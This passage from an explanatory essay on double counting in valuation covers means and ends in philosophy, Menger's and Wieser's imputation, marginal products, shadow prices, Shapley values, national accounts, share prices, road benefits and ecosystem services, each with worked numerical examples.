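In the examples so far, the means come before the end and help to cause it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also counts playing one measure of a sonata as a means to playing the sonata, and the measure is part of the performance. Raz distinguishes these two relations. He treats getting out of your chair as a precondition of travelling to Oxford, not part of the journey, but he treats flicking the switch as, in the circumstances, part of turning on the light.

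A means can also have value of its own, so deleting every means from the list can leave out some of the value. Suppose a day's hike is worth 20 to you, 12 for the pleasure of the walk up and 8 for the view from the top. The walk is also a means to the view. If you list the hike at 20, the walk at 12 and the view at 8, the total is 40, twice what the day is worth. You can fix this by listing either the hike alone or the walk and the view without the hike. If you delete the walk because it is "only a means" and keep just the view, you leave out 12 of the 20.

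Combining the reasons for the parts is harder when the parts are worth nothing separately. If a complete performance of a four-movement sonata is worth 20 and an incomplete one is worth nothing, leaving out any movement loses all 20, so there is a reason of weight 20 to play each one. The four reasons don't add up to 80, because they all concern the same performance. There is no obvious way to divide its value among the movements.

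### Knowledge and the coffee machine

The swamping problem about knowledge is the same puzzle, with true belief as the end and a reliable way of forming beliefs as the means. If a means adds no value once its end is achieved, a reliably formed true belief is worth no more than one reached by luck, yet most people think knowledge is worth more.

Linda Zagzebski's comparison with coffee can be put into numbers. Suppose a good cup is worth 10 and a bad one nothing. One machine makes good coffee nine times in ten and another half the time. Before you press the button, the expected value of a cup is 9 from the first machine and 5 from the second. Once you are drinking a good cup, it is worth 10 whichever machine made it. It would be a mistake to add the 9 to the 10, because the 9 was a forecast of this cup's value.

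Alvin Goldman and Erik Olsson, who defend reliabilism, accept that reliability doesn't improve the belief you already have, but argue that it makes further true beliefs more likely. Suppose you have a good cup of coffee and the two machines were equally likely to have made it. The good cup is some evidence that it came from the reliable machine, and the chance that the same machine's next cup will be good is about 76%. If you know that the cup came from the reliable machine, the chance is 90%. With a good cup worth 10, knowing this raises the expected value of the next cup by about 1.4. Adding that to the value of the cup you already have doesn't count anything twice.

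For beliefs, the argument relies on four ordinary regularities: people tend to meet the same kind of problem again, they usually still have the method that worked last time, they tend to use it, and it usually stays reliable. These regularities hold often enough to explain why we generally prefer knowledge. But they don't always hold, and a person who learns something reliably a minute before dying seems to know it just as well as anyone else. Kvanvig's complaint about regularities that might have failed is strongest in such cases.

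Goldman and Olsson's second reply is that we can come to value for itself something we first valued as a means. Because reliable methods regularly lead to truth, we may come to value them even when they bring nothing more. If reliability has acquired terminal value, that value should be counted in addition to the value of the true belief. But a miser also comes to value coins for their own sake, and few people would conclude that this makes the coins worth more than what they can buy.

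## Valuing a resource when several are needed for one benefit

Each movement of the sonata seemed to be worth the full 20, because leaving out any one of them loses the whole performance. Owners of tools, land and materials face the same problem whenever several resources have to work together. They also need actual figures to decide what to buy, sell and protect.

Economists usually value a resource at the margin. Its *marginal value* is the change in the best attainable total when its owner gains or loses one unit. The definition uses the best attainable total because an owner who loses something will replan to make the best use of what is left.

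Suppose an agent needs a map to find the treasure room and a key to open it. The treasure is worth 10, and for simplicity there is no discounting in this section. The agent gets 10 with both items and nothing with only one. Losing either item therefore reduces the agent's payoff by 10, so each has a marginal value of 10. These marginal values add up to 20, twice what the treasure is worth. Now suppose the agent knows the way and has two copies of the key. Losing one copy doesn't change the payoff, because the other still opens the door. Each copy therefore has a marginal value of 0, although the two together are worth 10.

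Goods that are worth more together than the sum of what each is worth alone are *complements*, and goods that are worth less together are *substitutes*. Write V(AB) for the best total with both goods, and V(A) and V(B) for the best totals with one. Losing A costs V(AB) − V(B), and losing B costs V(AB) − V(A). The two losses add up to

2 · V(AB) − V(A) − V(B)

The losses add up to more than V(AB) exactly when V(AB) is more than V(A) + V(B). So for two goods, the sum of the losses is more than the total value if the goods are complements, less if they are substitutes, and equal to it only if neither good affects the other's value.

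Valuing the map or the key at 10 is correct as long as the agent still has the other item. If a thief takes only the map and offers to sell it back for 8, the agent should pay, because it will then get a treasure worth 10. If the thief takes both items and wants 8 for each, the agent should refuse, because it would be paying 16 for the same treasure. The value of the pair is what the agent would lose if both items were taken, which is 10.

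### Menger's loss rule and Wieser's objection

Nineteenth-century economists met this problem when they asked how much of a product's value to attribute to the land, labour and equipment used to make it. They called this *imputation*. According to an essay in Mises Daily, earlier economists had not treated it as a general problem, although they had to settle particular cases whenever they discussed how to distribute income.

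Some answers were crude. According to *Economic essays*, some people argued that labour should receive the whole product because there would be no product without it, while others used much the same argument to give nearly everything to capital. If people argued this way for every factor of production, the claims would add up to almost four times the product.

The Austrian economist Carl Menger pointed out, in a chapter of his *Principles of Economics* (1871) introduced by Comegna, that a farmer without fertilizer still harvests some grain, and can make up part of the shortfall with more land or labour. Even when a product needs its ingredients in fixed proportions, as some chemicals do, the others can be used in a different product if one is missing. So usually only part of a product depends on any one input. Menger concluded that an input's value (in modern terms, its marginal value) is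 the difference between the satisfactions people can attain with it and those they could attain without it, if they use everything economically in both cases.

But Menger also held that the inputs to a product are together worth what people expect the product to be worth. Wieser, in *Natural Value* (1889), gave an example in which these two claims conflict. Three inputs together yield a product worth 10. Each could instead add 3 to the return of some other group of inputs. If the owner loses one of the three, the product worth 10 is gone, but the remaining two can earn 6 elsewhere, so the loss is 4. The same is true of each input, so valuing each by the loss makes the three worth 12 together, which is more than the 10 they can produce.

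Wieser's arithmetic is right, and he also found where the extra 2 comes from. Used separately, the inputs would earn 3 each, or 9 in total, so combining them gains a surplus of 1. Each loss of 4 consists of the 3 that the input could earn elsewhere plus the whole surplus, so adding the three losses counts the surplus three times instead of once. The example assumes that the two remaining inputs can do no better than 3 each. If they could make something worth 7 together, each loss would be 3 and the losses would add up to 9, which is 1 less than all three inputs produce together.

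Wieser concluded that an input's value should depend on what its owner gets from having it, and not, as Menger held, on what would happen if it disappeared. He added that two people with the same inputs and the same best plan must value those inputs equally, even if one of them has a better second plan. Under Menger's rule, the person with the worse second plan would value each input more highly. If that person's inputs could earn only 2 each elsewhere, losing one would reduce the total by 10 − 4 = 6.

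This is a good objection to using the rule to divide up a product, since three inputs valued at 6 each would total 18, but the product is worth only 10. It is a weak objection to using the rule to guide the protection of a single input, because the person with the worse second plan would lose 6 without that input and should be willing to pay more for a lock.

The same difference appears in an example from *An Introduction to the Theory of Value* (Smart, 1910), where a matched pair of horses is worth 100, but horse A alone is worth 50 and horse B alone 40. Someone who owns both loses 60 if A is lost, or 50 if B is lost instead. These losses add up to 110, which is more than the pair is worth.

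Smart also describes a division that does add up, which he takes from another Austrian economist, Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk. A builder may be unable to finish a house without one more load of bricks, but the load is worth only what bricks are worth in their other uses, because the builder can get another. The method therefore assigns each replaceable member of a group its value elsewhere and assigns the rest to the irreplaceable member. In a group worth 100, if two replaceable members are worth 10 and 20 elsewhere, the third is assigned 70, even if it would be worth only 30 alone. Wieser raised the case of a group with several irreplaceable members, such as a mine and the skill of the person who runs it. The method gives no way to divide the value between them, or between a unique key and a unique map.

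### Wieser's equations

Wieser began his own solution with a hunter whose life depends on hitting a tiger with the last cartridge. If success is worth 100, the rifle (x) and the cartridge (y) are together worth 100, but this gives only one equation with two unknowns, so it can't determine the value of either.

Most inputs are easier to value because people use them in many combinations. Wieser added a third input, z, and two more products:

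- x + y = 100
- 2x + 3z = 290
- 4y + 5z = 590

These equations have one solution, x = 40, y = 60 and z = 70. If each input receives its amount in every product, the shares add up to exactly the return.

Wieser required at least as many equations as unknowns, and he was confident there would be enough, because iron and coal go into far more combinations than there are kinds of input. But if there are more equations than unknowns, they may have no solution. Suppose one x and one z could together make a product worth 115. The first three equations imply that those inputs are worth 110 together, so no set of values fits all four. Wieser expected people to correct their estimates against one another until they reached the right division, but he did not explain which equation they should change.

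### When marginal products use up the total

Another way to make the shares add up is to look at small changes in each input. A farmer can value one more worker by how much that worker would add to the harvest, without knowing what would happen if every worker left. The *marginal product* of an input is the rate at which output rises when that input increases slightly and the others stay fixed. Philip Wicksteed tried to prove that if every unit of each input is paid its marginal product, the payments add up to the whole output. *Review of Philip H. Wicksteed’s Essay on the Co-ordination of the Laws* (Flux, 1894) gave a shorter proof using a theorem by the mathematician Leonhard Euler.

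The proof needs one assumption, now called *constant returns to scale*: multiplying all the inputs by some number multiplies the output by the same number. Suppose x and y both rise by 1%. Output P then also rises by 1%. For small changes, this rise is the sum of what the extra x adds and what the extra y adds, which is 1% of x times its marginal product plus 1% of y times its marginal product. Multiplying everything by 100 gives

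x · (marginal product of x) + y · (marginal product of y) = P

Suppose a farm with x acres of land and y workers has an output of √(xy). With 4 acres and 9 workers, output is √36 = 6. The marginal product of an acre is ½ · √(y/x) = 0.75, and that of a worker is ½ · √(x/y) = 1/3. Valuing each input at its marginal product gives 4 × 0.75 = 3 for the land and 9 × 1/3 = 3 for the workers, which add up to the output of 6.

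If the farm lost all its land, it would lose the whole 6, and it would lose the same amount if it lost all its workers. Paying for each input at the full amount lost without it would therefore cost 12. Paying by marginal products avoids this because the farm pays for every acre only what the last small piece of land adds.

J. A. Hobson and W. M. Adriance still objected that the last worker's output depends on all the other workers and the equipment, so any attempt to separate the contributions would lead to double counting. *Economic essays* answers them with Euler's theorem and says that Hobson never understood the use of very small differences. The size of the units matters a little. Removing one worker from the farm reduces output by 0.343 instead of 0.333, and removing one acre reduces it by 0.804 instead of 0.75. At these rates the claims add up to about 6.3, which is more than total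 output, but the excess disappears as the units get smaller.

Constant returns matter much more. Suppose output is xy, with x = 2 and y = 3. Output is again 6, but doubling both inputs would raise it to 24. The marginal product of x is 3 and that of y is 2, so x is credited with 2 × 3 = 6 and y with 3 × 2 = 6. Each input is credited with the entire output, so the total of 12 counts it twice. In general, if multiplying the inputs by k multiplies output by kⁿ (here n is 2), the credits add up to n times the output. When n is less than 1, they add up to less than the output. If output is the fourth root of xy, for example, inputs of 2 and 8 produce 2 but are credited with only 0.5 each.

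Flux notes that Wicksteed did not think constant returns held everywhere. Wicksteed excluded monopolies in general but thought constant returns a fair assumption for most businesses that supply a small part of their market. The assumption needs to hold only for small changes around the present scale of production.

Flux also settles an old question about rent. One school treated rent as what is left after paying for the other inputs, while Wicksteed treated it as the marginal product of land. On the farm with constant returns, paying the workers leaves 6 − 3 = 3, and the marginal product of the land is also 3. These are two ways of calculating the same amount, so a landlord could not claim both.

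### Shadow prices

Many decisions involve several products competing for the same resources. A *linear programme* is a problem of this kind in which both the benefits and the use of resources are proportional to the amounts produced. Suppose a baker has 10 kilos of flour and 8 hours of oven time. A batch of bread needs 2 kilos and 1 hour and is worth 8. A batch of cake needs 1 kilo and 2 hours and is worth 7. The baker can make fractions of a batch, and nothing else matters. With b batches of bread and c of cake, the problem is to make 8b + 7c as large as possible while keeping to two limits:

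- flour: 2b + c ≤ 10
- oven time: b + 2c ≤ 8

Baking only bread uses up the flour after 5 batches and gives a value of 40. Baking only cake uses up the oven time after 4 batches and gives 28. Baking 4 batches of bread and 2 of cake uses up both resources and gives 4 × 8 + 2 × 7 = 46.

The *shadow price* of a resource is its marginal value under the best plan. Let p be the price of a kilo of flour and q the price of an hour of oven time. If the resources in each batch are worth as much as the batch, then 2p + q = 8 and p + 2q = 7, so p = 3 and q = 2. These prices match the gain from one more unit of each resource. With an eleventh kilo of flour, the baker would make 4⅔ batches of bread and 1⅔ of cake, worth 49. With a ninth hour of oven time instead, the best total would be 48.

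The same prices can be used to prove that no plan is worth more than 46. The value of any plan, 8b + 7c, equals 3 × (2b + c) + 2 × (b + 2c), which is 3 for each kilo it uses and 2 for each hour. A plan can use at most 10 kilos and 8 hours, so its value is at most 30 + 16 = 46.

This is an example of *duality*. The prices solve a second linear programme, called the dual, which minimises the total value of the stock while keeping the resources in each batch worth at least as much as the batch. Whenever a linear programme has a best plan, this minimum value equals the value of that plan. Dreyfus and Freimer (1961), in *A new approach to the duality theory of mathematical programming*, derived duality by treating the best return as a function of the inputs available, and compared their method to dynamic programming, the field of Bellman's equation. In dynamic programming terms, the flour and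 oven time are the baker's state, and 46 is the value of that state.

One may therefore count the bread and cake or the resources that will make them, but never both. Halfway through, the baker has 2 batches of bread and 1 of cake, worth 23. The remaining 5 kilos and 4 hours are worth another 15 + 8 = 23, and the total is still 46. Adding the value of the flour already in the bread would count it a second time. (National accounts have to deal with the same problem when one firm's output is another firm's input.)

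The baker's two price equations have the same form as Wieser's. Duality also shows that the equations hold only for products in the best plan, which settles which ones to use when there are more equations than prices to find. Suppose the baker could also make a pie from 1 kilo of flour and 1 hour of oven time, which are together worth 5. If the pie is worth 4, the baker shouldn't make it, so its equation doesn't apply. If the pie is worth 6, the current plan is no longer the best one, and both the plan and the prices have to change.

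Shadow prices measure the value of small changes in the supply of a resource. All 10 kilos of flour are worth 30 at the shadow price, but without them the baker would lose the full 46, because nothing can be baked without flour. The first 4 kilos would go into cake and bring 7 each, while the other 6 bring 3 each. If the baker can make only whole batches, an eleventh kilo adds 1 instead of 3, and losing the tenth reduces the total by 7.

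The key and the map still have no unique prices. Treating them as the two resources in a linear programme gives only one condition, that their prices add up to 10. Prices of 10 and 0 satisfy it, and so do 5 and 5. A second map would add 0 and losing the only one would take away 10, so the map's price can be anything from 0 to 10. Duality makes the prices add up, but it does not determine how to divide the value between the two resources, which is the problem Wieser found with the hunter's rifle and cartridge.

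### The Shapley value

The *Shapley value*, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, always gives a single answer. To calculate it, we add the goods one at a time and credit each with the amount by which it raises the total. We repeat this for every possible order, and each good's share is the average of its credits. In any one order, the total rises from zero to the full value of the group, so the shares add up to that value.

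Whichever of the key and the map comes first adds 0 and the other adds 10, so each gets 5 on average. With two copies of the key, the first adds 10 and the second adds 0, so each copy also gets 5 on average.

| Goods | Worth together | Cost of losing each | Sum of losses | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and map | 10 | 10 and 10 | 20 | 5 and 5 |
| Two copies of the key | 10 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 5 and 5 |
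| Horses A and B | 100 | 60 and 50 | 110 | 55 and 45 |
| Wieser's three inputs | 10 | 4 each | 12 | 3⅓ each |

In Wieser's example, the first two inputs to arrive add 3 each and the last adds 4, for a total of 10. Menger's rule assigns 4 to every input, as if each were the last to arrive, so the assigned values sum to 12.

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* lists the conditions that lead to this rule. The shares must add up to the total, and members that never contribute anything must get nothing. Changing the members' names must not change their shares. If the same members take part in two projects, each member's share in the combined project must be the sum of its shares in the two. Only the Shapley value satisfies all these conditions.

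*Shapley values an introductory example*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, works through a card game in which three players' shares add up to their team's 300 points. It recommends Shapley values partly because they help to avoid double counting. That is a good reason to use them for dividing the winnings, but it doesn't show that a player's share is the right number to use in a decision.

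The two treasure cases show why. An agent that already has the key should buy the map for 7, since it will gain 10. An agent that already has one key should not pay even 3 for a spare that will certainly never be needed. The Shapley value is 5 in both cases, so an agent that treated it as its maximum price would refuse the map and buy the spare key. If an agent starts with nothing and the key and map are on sale for 7 each, it should buy neither, because together they cost 14 and the treasure is worth only 10.

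Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, makes the same objection to judging an act by one's share of what a group achieves. In his example, retold by the magazine Philosophy Now, four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save a hundred miners. You could join three others there, or go elsewhere and save ten people by yourself. If you go elsewhere, a fifth person will take your place. If you join the three and the fifth person does too, your share is twenty lives, which is more than ten. But the miners will be saved either way, so if you join, ten people die needlessly.

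*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* quotes a second case, in which saving a hundred people takes all four of the available rescuers. Each rescuer's share is 25 lives, so a rescuer who went by shares would leave to save fifty people elsewhere, and the hundred would die. But given that the others come, each rescuer makes a difference of a hundred lives. The essay compares this to a debate in which two of three judges vote for the winner. The winner and those two judges can each truthfully say that the result depended on them. These claims are compatible, but adding them up would count one victory three times.

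Marginal values can also mislead when several choices are made together. Throwing away one of two spare keys loses no value, but throwing away both loses 10. Parfit allows for such cases by holding that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if it makes no difference by itself.

Machine learning researchers use Shapley values to score training examples. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) points out that a fair score is not necessarily a good basis for choosing which examples to keep. Suppose the agent has room in its bag for two of three items: a coin worth 4 and two copies of the key, either of which gets it the treasure, worth 10. The Shapley values are 5 for each key and 4 for the coin. If the agent takes the two items with the highest values, it gets both keys and a total of 10, but one key and the coin would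 bring 14.

Merely rescaling the shares does not help here, because the agent with the bag would still take two keys. *WeightedSHAP* (2022), which concerns how much each input to a model affects its predictions, notes that multiplying every Shapley value by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged. The values then no longer add up to the total, but that doesn't matter to anyone who only needs a ranking.

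Choosing one item at a time by marginal value would fill this bag correctly. The agent would take a key first, for 10, and then the coin, because the second key would add nothing. But if the choice were between the coin, the map and a key that is useless without the map, an agent using the same method would take the coin first and end with 4. To get the 10, the agent has to consider the key and the map together.

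## Intermediate goods, asset prices and project benefits

Most firms sell to other firms, so anyone adding up a country's output has to avoid counting flour once as flour and again as part of the bread. Suppose a farmer sells wheat to a miller for 1, the miller sells flour to a baker for 2, and the baker sells bread to households for 4. Their sales total 7, but the households get bread worth 4.

Statisticians can reach the right figure in two ways. They can count only *final output* (here, the bread) and leave out *intermediate goods*, which firms use up in making something else. Or they can sum every firm's *value added*, which is its output minus the intermediate goods it uses up.

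| Firm | Sales | Bought from other firms | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Miller | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Baker | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 3 | 4 |

The two methods agree because each sale between firms is added in the last column as the seller's output and subtracted there as the buyer's cost, so the wheat and flour cancel out and the bread remains. The United Nations' *Introduction* to the System of National Accounts, the international standard for national accounting, defines value added in the same way and treats it as each producer's contribution to gross domestic product (GDP). In the current edition, the chapter *Production account* (2025) covers the account in which statisticians do the subtraction.

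Total sales also depend on who owns what. If the miller buys the bakery, the flour is no longer sold and total sales fall from 7 to 5, although people eat the same bread. Value added is still 4, with 1 from the farmer and 3 from the merged firm.

Whether a good is intermediate depends on what happens to it during the year. Suppose the baker uses only half the flour this year, sells bread worth 2 and stores flour worth 1. Output for the year is 3, because the stored flour counts as an addition to stocks. Next year the baker turns that flour into bread worth another 2. Output that year is 2 − 1 = 1, because the flour was already counted, and the two-year total is still 4.

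Machines are harder to account for because they wear out slowly. Suppose a toolmaker sells a baker an oven for 3, and the baker uses it to make bread worth 4 a year for three years, until it wears out. The oven counts as investment when the baker buys it, so GDP over the three years includes 3 for the oven and 12 for the bread. But the price of the bread has to cover the cost of the oven, and households got only the bread, worth 12. Statisticians can correct for this by deducting depreciation, here 1 a year, which gives a *net* total of 12. The "gross" in GDP means that depreciation has not been deducted.

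These accounts treat bread as "final" because they stop where the household buys it, but a final good need not be valuable for its own sake. People want bread because they enjoy it and it keeps them alive. The United Nations acknowledges that national accountants routinely warn against treating GDP as a direct measure of well-being.

### Share prices

A share also gets its value from what comes later. Its owner receives next year's dividend and can then sell the share, so

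price today = (next year's dividend + next year's price) ÷ (1 + required return)

The *required return* is what investors could earn on other investments with the same risk. If it is 5%, dividing by 1.05 has the same effect as a discount factor of about 0.95, and the equation has the same form as the one for the value of a state. (The only difference is that the price leaves out any dividend the company has just paid.)

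Next year's price depends in the same way on the dividend and price of the year after. Replacing each price in turn shows that today's price equals the sum of all discounted dividends, provided that the remaining price, discounted back to today, shrinks towards zero. So an investor who plans to sell in a year can agree on the price with one who plans never to sell. The first counts one dividend and a resale price, and the second counts all the dividends. Someone who counted all the dividends and the resale price would count every dividend after the sale twice.

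The analyst John Burr Williams argued in 1938 against counting *earnings*, the company's profits, even though they belong to the shareholders whether or not the company pays them out. The CFA Institute (2012), an association of investment professionals, quotes his reason: "Earnings are only a means to an end".

A savings account in Penman's *What Matters in Company Valuation* illustrates the problem. It holds 100 euros and pays 5% a year, and the owner withdraws all the earnings. Earnings and withdrawals are therefore both 5 euros a year. At a required return of 5%, 5 euros a year for ever is worth 5 ÷ 0.05 = 100 euros, whether we discount the earnings or the withdrawals.

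Now suppose the owner leaves the first year's 5 in the account and withdraws all later earnings. The withdrawals are 0 in the first year and 5.25 in every later year. At the end of the first year, the later withdrawals are worth 5.25 ÷ 0.05 = 105, which is 100 today, so the account is still worth 100. Discounting the earnings instead of the withdrawals gives 104.76, because it also includes the first year's 5, worth 4.76 today. This counts the 5 twice, because the later withdrawals already include the 0.25 a year that it earns, and 0.25 a year forever is worth 5.

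The error grows if the owner keeps reinvesting. If annual payments grow at a rate g and the required return is r, the series is worth its first payment divided by r − g. If the owner always leaves half the earnings in the account, the balance grows by 2.5% a year.

| Share of earnings withdrawn | First withdrawal | Growth per year | Withdrawals, discounted | Earnings, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
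| All | 5.00 | 0% | 100 | 100 |
| Half | 2.50 | 2.5% | 100 | 200 |
| A quarter | 1.25 | 3.75% | 100 | 400 |

If the owner never withdraws anything, the sum of discounted earnings grows without limit and the sum of discounted withdrawals is zero. Both answers are wrong for an owner who will close the account one day. The balance on the closing date is worth 100 today, whatever that date is, so a sum of withdrawals that leaves it out undercounts the account's value.

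In 1961 the economists Merton Miller and Franco Modigliani described two ways to correct for reinvestment when valuing a company. An analyst can subtract what the company reinvests from each year's earnings, leaving the cash available to shareholders, or count all the earnings but charge later years for the extra capital they use. Under the second method, the 5 left in the savings account at the end of the first year carries a charge of 0.25 a year. Earnings after the charge are then 5 every year, and the account is again worth 100. McGraw Hill's *Accrual Accounting and Valuation* also charges earnings growth at the required rate, so that investors don't pay too much for it.

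Reinvestment can still make a company more valuable. Suppose the 5 earns 8% instead of 5%. The owner can then withdraw 5.40 a year from the second year on, which is worth 108 at the end of the first year and 102.86 today. The extra 2.86 is a real gain, and the value of the withdrawals already includes it. The method with the charge gives the same answer, because earnings after the charge are 5 in the first year and 5.15 in each later year.

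The same 5 can also get into a valuation twice through the formula for a growing dividend. Ohlson and Rueangsuwan (2026), in *Formal Equity Valuation*, discuss a standard textbook version, in which a share is worth

K · X ÷ (r − g)

where X is next year's earnings and K is the fraction the company pays out. They complain that the formula treats K and g as unrelated, although a company that pays out more has less to reinvest and should grow more slowly. The savings account shows how much this matters. With half the earnings withdrawn, the formula gives 2.5 ÷ 0.025 = 100. If an analyst raises K to 1 and leaves g at 2.5%, it gives 200. The analyst has assumed that the owner spends the money and also leaves it in the account to grow.

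Adding the value of a company's assets to the value of its future earnings is a similar error. The account holds 100 and its future earnings are worth 100, but an owner who adds them to get 200 counts both the money and everything it will produce. *Residual income valuation* starts with the assets and adds only the value of earnings above the required return on them. The account earns 5 a year and its required return is also 5, so nothing is added and the total stays at 100. A company with assets of 100 that earns 8 a year and pays it all out has residual income of 3 a year. At the same 5% rate, that is worth 60, so the company is worth 160. Discounting its dividends of 8 a year gives the same figure.

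According to *Over Valuation*, some poor company valuations by professionals also double count the interest on cash that the company retains. If a company will have 10 of spare cash next year and keep it in the bank at 5%, a valuer can count either the 10 or the interest of 0.50 a year forever. Discounted at 5%, each is worth 9.52 today, so counting both doubles the value of the cash.

Earnings are still useful for valuing a company. Ohlson and Rueangsuwan note that investors rarely forecast a full series of dividends, and they recommend focusing on expected earnings and the ratio of the share price to those earnings. The savings account is worth 20 times next year's earnings however much the owner withdraws. Next year's earnings come only from money already in the account, so they include nothing from reinvestment. Double counting starts when someone adds the earnings of later years without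 deducting any reinvestment that helped produce them.

### Travel time and house prices

Houses raise the same problem when a government decides whether to build a road. Suppose a village has 1,000 households, and a new road would save each of them travel time worth 500 a year, for ever. Discounted at 5% a year, those savings are worth 10,000 per household and 10 million for the village. The road costs 14 million, so on these figures the government shouldn't build it.

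But house prices in the village will also rise. If many similar households are looking for homes, they will bid up to 10,000 more for a house that saves them 500 a year. Economists say that the house price *capitalises* the saving, meaning that it includes the value of the yearly benefit as a lump sum. An official who adds the 10 million rise in house prices to the 10 million of saved time gets 20 million, which makes the road appear worth building.

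A single sale shows why this is wrong. The seller gets 10,000 more for the house. The buyer pays that extra 10,000 but receives time savings worth 10,000, and so breaks even. Together they are 10,000 better off. If the price rises by only 6,000, the seller gains 6,000 and the buyer gains 4,000, for the same total. House prices help show who benefits from the road, and an owner who sells to a newcomer may benefit more than anyone who drives on it.

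Part of a rise in prices does count as an additional benefit when it reflects something the appraisal left out. Suppose prices go up by 12,000 rather than 10,000 because the road also takes lorries off the main street and residents value the quiet at 100 a year. The official should add only the extra 2,000 per house, or 2 million in total, and only if the appraisal doesn't already count noise.

House prices can also miss benefits. If 400 drivers from elsewhere use the road and each saves time worth 500 a year, they gain 4 million between them, none of which shows up in the price of houses in the village. The total benefit is then 10 + 2 + 4 = 16 million, which exceeds the road's cost of 14 million. The price rise alone (12 million) and the time savings alone (14 million) both understate this total, and adding them together overstates it at 26 million.

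Land that changes use needs separate treatment. Suppose the road turns a field worth 5,000 into a building plot worth 30,000, and preparing the plot costs 10,000. The gain is 15,000. An appraisal that includes only current drivers misses this gain because it leaves out the plot's future residents. If it also includes those residents' time savings, it already covers at least part of the gain, since the savings are one reason for the plot's high price. The new residents might otherwise have built elsewhere. If a plot elsewhere would have brought a gain of 6,000 and now stays a field, the road's contribution is only 9,000.

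### What nature contributes

Lakes and forests lack most of these market prices, and they also lack agreed units. Unlike a loaf or a house, a lake has no obvious unit to count. It could enter an account as clean water, fish, fishing trips or the chemical processes that keep the water clean. Someone who lists them all will probably count many of the same benefits several times.

Boyd and Banzhaf (2007), in *What are ecosystem services?*, propose to count only *final* services, which they define as "components of nature, directly enjoyed, consumed, or used to yield human well-being." They compare nature's intermediate products to the steel in a car. The price of the car includes the value of the steel, just as the value of fish to anglers includes the value of the plants and insects the fish live on.

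The same thing can be final for one purpose and intermediate for another. Water quality matters to an angler mainly because it affects how many fish there are, so an account of angling should include the fish and leave out water quality. A household deciding whether to boil its water cares about water quality directly, so there it is a final service. Boyd and Banzhaf point out that in national accounts, too, statisticians count apples that shops sell but not apples that a factory makes into apple sauce.

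They also leave out the fish that anglers catch. A catch depends on skill, time and tackle as well as on the lake, so a better hook could increase it without any change in the lake. The final service is the fish population, and the catch is a benefit that people produce by combining that population with their own effort.

Suppose 100 more fish in a lake would lead to 20 more catches, each worth 5. An additional fish then has a marginal value of 0.2 × 5 = 1, and the whole increase is worth 100. An accountant can list 100 fish at 1 each or 20 catches at 5 each, but listing both counts the same value twice and gives 200. Boyd and Banzhaf prefer listing the fish because this measures nature's contribution in its own units and keeps the quantity separate from the price.

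Adding the value of nature to GDP can also cause double counting. Suppose shops sell sea fish for 100, of which 30 comes from the wild fish stock and 70 from boats, fuel and labour. A lake also gives anglers enjoyment worth 40 that nobody pays for. An index of everything nature provides would include the 30 and the 40, for a total of 70. GDP already includes the 30 in the price of the sea fish, so adding the index to GDP gives 170 instead of the correct 140. Boyd and Banzhaf therefore distinguish this index from a "green GDP", which adds only the services missing from GDP.

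Unclear categories are only one cause of double counting in this field. An ecosystem's parts affect one another in ways that researchers often don't fully understand, so two entries that look separate may be part of the same causal chain. Some services also exclude each other. A forest can supply timber if it is felled or shade for walkers if it is left standing, so adding the two values overstates what it can provide. Two districts on the same river may each claim its clean water, and a national total would then count it twice. Different valuation methods can also measure the same benefit, as when a study estimates the value of a view from house prices and adds what residents say they would pay to keep it.

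Counting only final services or benefits prevents double counting along chains of intermediate goods, but not other kinds. The timber and the shade are both final benefits, so both would stay on the list, and the view could still be counted twice, once through house prices and once through the survey. Researchers therefore also need to define the area and period they are measuring, use one classification throughout, and check what each valuation method already covers.

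One objection to counting only final services is that it can hide the loss of what sustains them. Suppose a marsh shelters young fish that later supply a lake fishery worth 10 a year. If someone drains the marsh in December, the fish are still in the lake, so that year's account shows the usual 10 and does not reveal the loss of the marsh.

Boyd and Banzhaf accept that, besides counting current services, a full account may need to deduct depreciation for damage to ecosystems, including intermediate parts such as the marsh. At a 5% discount rate, permanently losing fish worth 10 a year is a loss of 200, so the year's result becomes 10 − 200 = −190. Calculating the 200 requires a biological model of how many fish will be missing in later years, which they think is possible only in some cases at present. Their preference for measuring current services first is practical, but it means the accounts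 will often be least informative about slow damage.

Their treatment of forests and climate has the same weakness. They leave carbon storage by forests off the list because any damage from rising seas will appear in the accounts as damage to beaches. That avoids double counting, but the beach may disappear decades after the forest is cut down. Until then, the accounts would show the loss only if they included a charge for depreciation.

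This charge can itself lead to double counting. The deduction of 200 for the marsh is the discounted value of the 10 that will be lost in every later year. Someone deciding whether to drain the marsh might add the deduction to those discounted losses and get 400. Discounting all of a company's earnings is the same mistake. In both cases, the total includes a change in an asset's value as well as the later benefits that the change represents.

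### Scoring options on several criteria

Public bodies often compare projects by giving them points, which avoids pricing but does not prevent double counting. Suppose a council can restore the marsh or build an embankment, and it scores both options out of 10 on fish, clean water, angling and flood safety, with equal weight for each. In Keeney's terms, angling and flood safety are the fundamental objectives here, and the fish and clean water are means to the angling.

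| Objective | Marsh | Embankment |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyable angling | 8 | 4 |
| Safety from floods | 4 | 9 |
| **Fundamental objectives only** | **12** | **13** |
| Plenty of fish | 8 | 4 |
| Clean water for the fish | 8 | 4 |
| **With the means included** | **28** | **21** |

The embankment scores one point higher on the fundamental objectives. Counting the fish and the water as well reverses the result, as the extra safety lines did for the pipeline routes.

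Before crossing out the two extra lines, though, the council should ask why people want each of them. People want the fish for angling, so that line can go. But they may also drink the water, and the fundamental objectives in the table don't include safe drinking water. In that case, deleting "clean water" as a means to angling would leave out a real benefit. The council should replace it with a line for safe drinking water and score the projects on that. If the marsh scores 7 and the embankment 5, the marsh wins by 19 to 18 overall.

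## Planning when one action serves several goals

Counting a benefit twice makes a plan look better than it is, and counting a cost twice makes it look worse. In Nair's bridge example, someone who subtracts the full toll from the value of the film and again from the value of the dinner will reject both outings, even though they would pay the toll only once and the two outings together are worth more than the toll.

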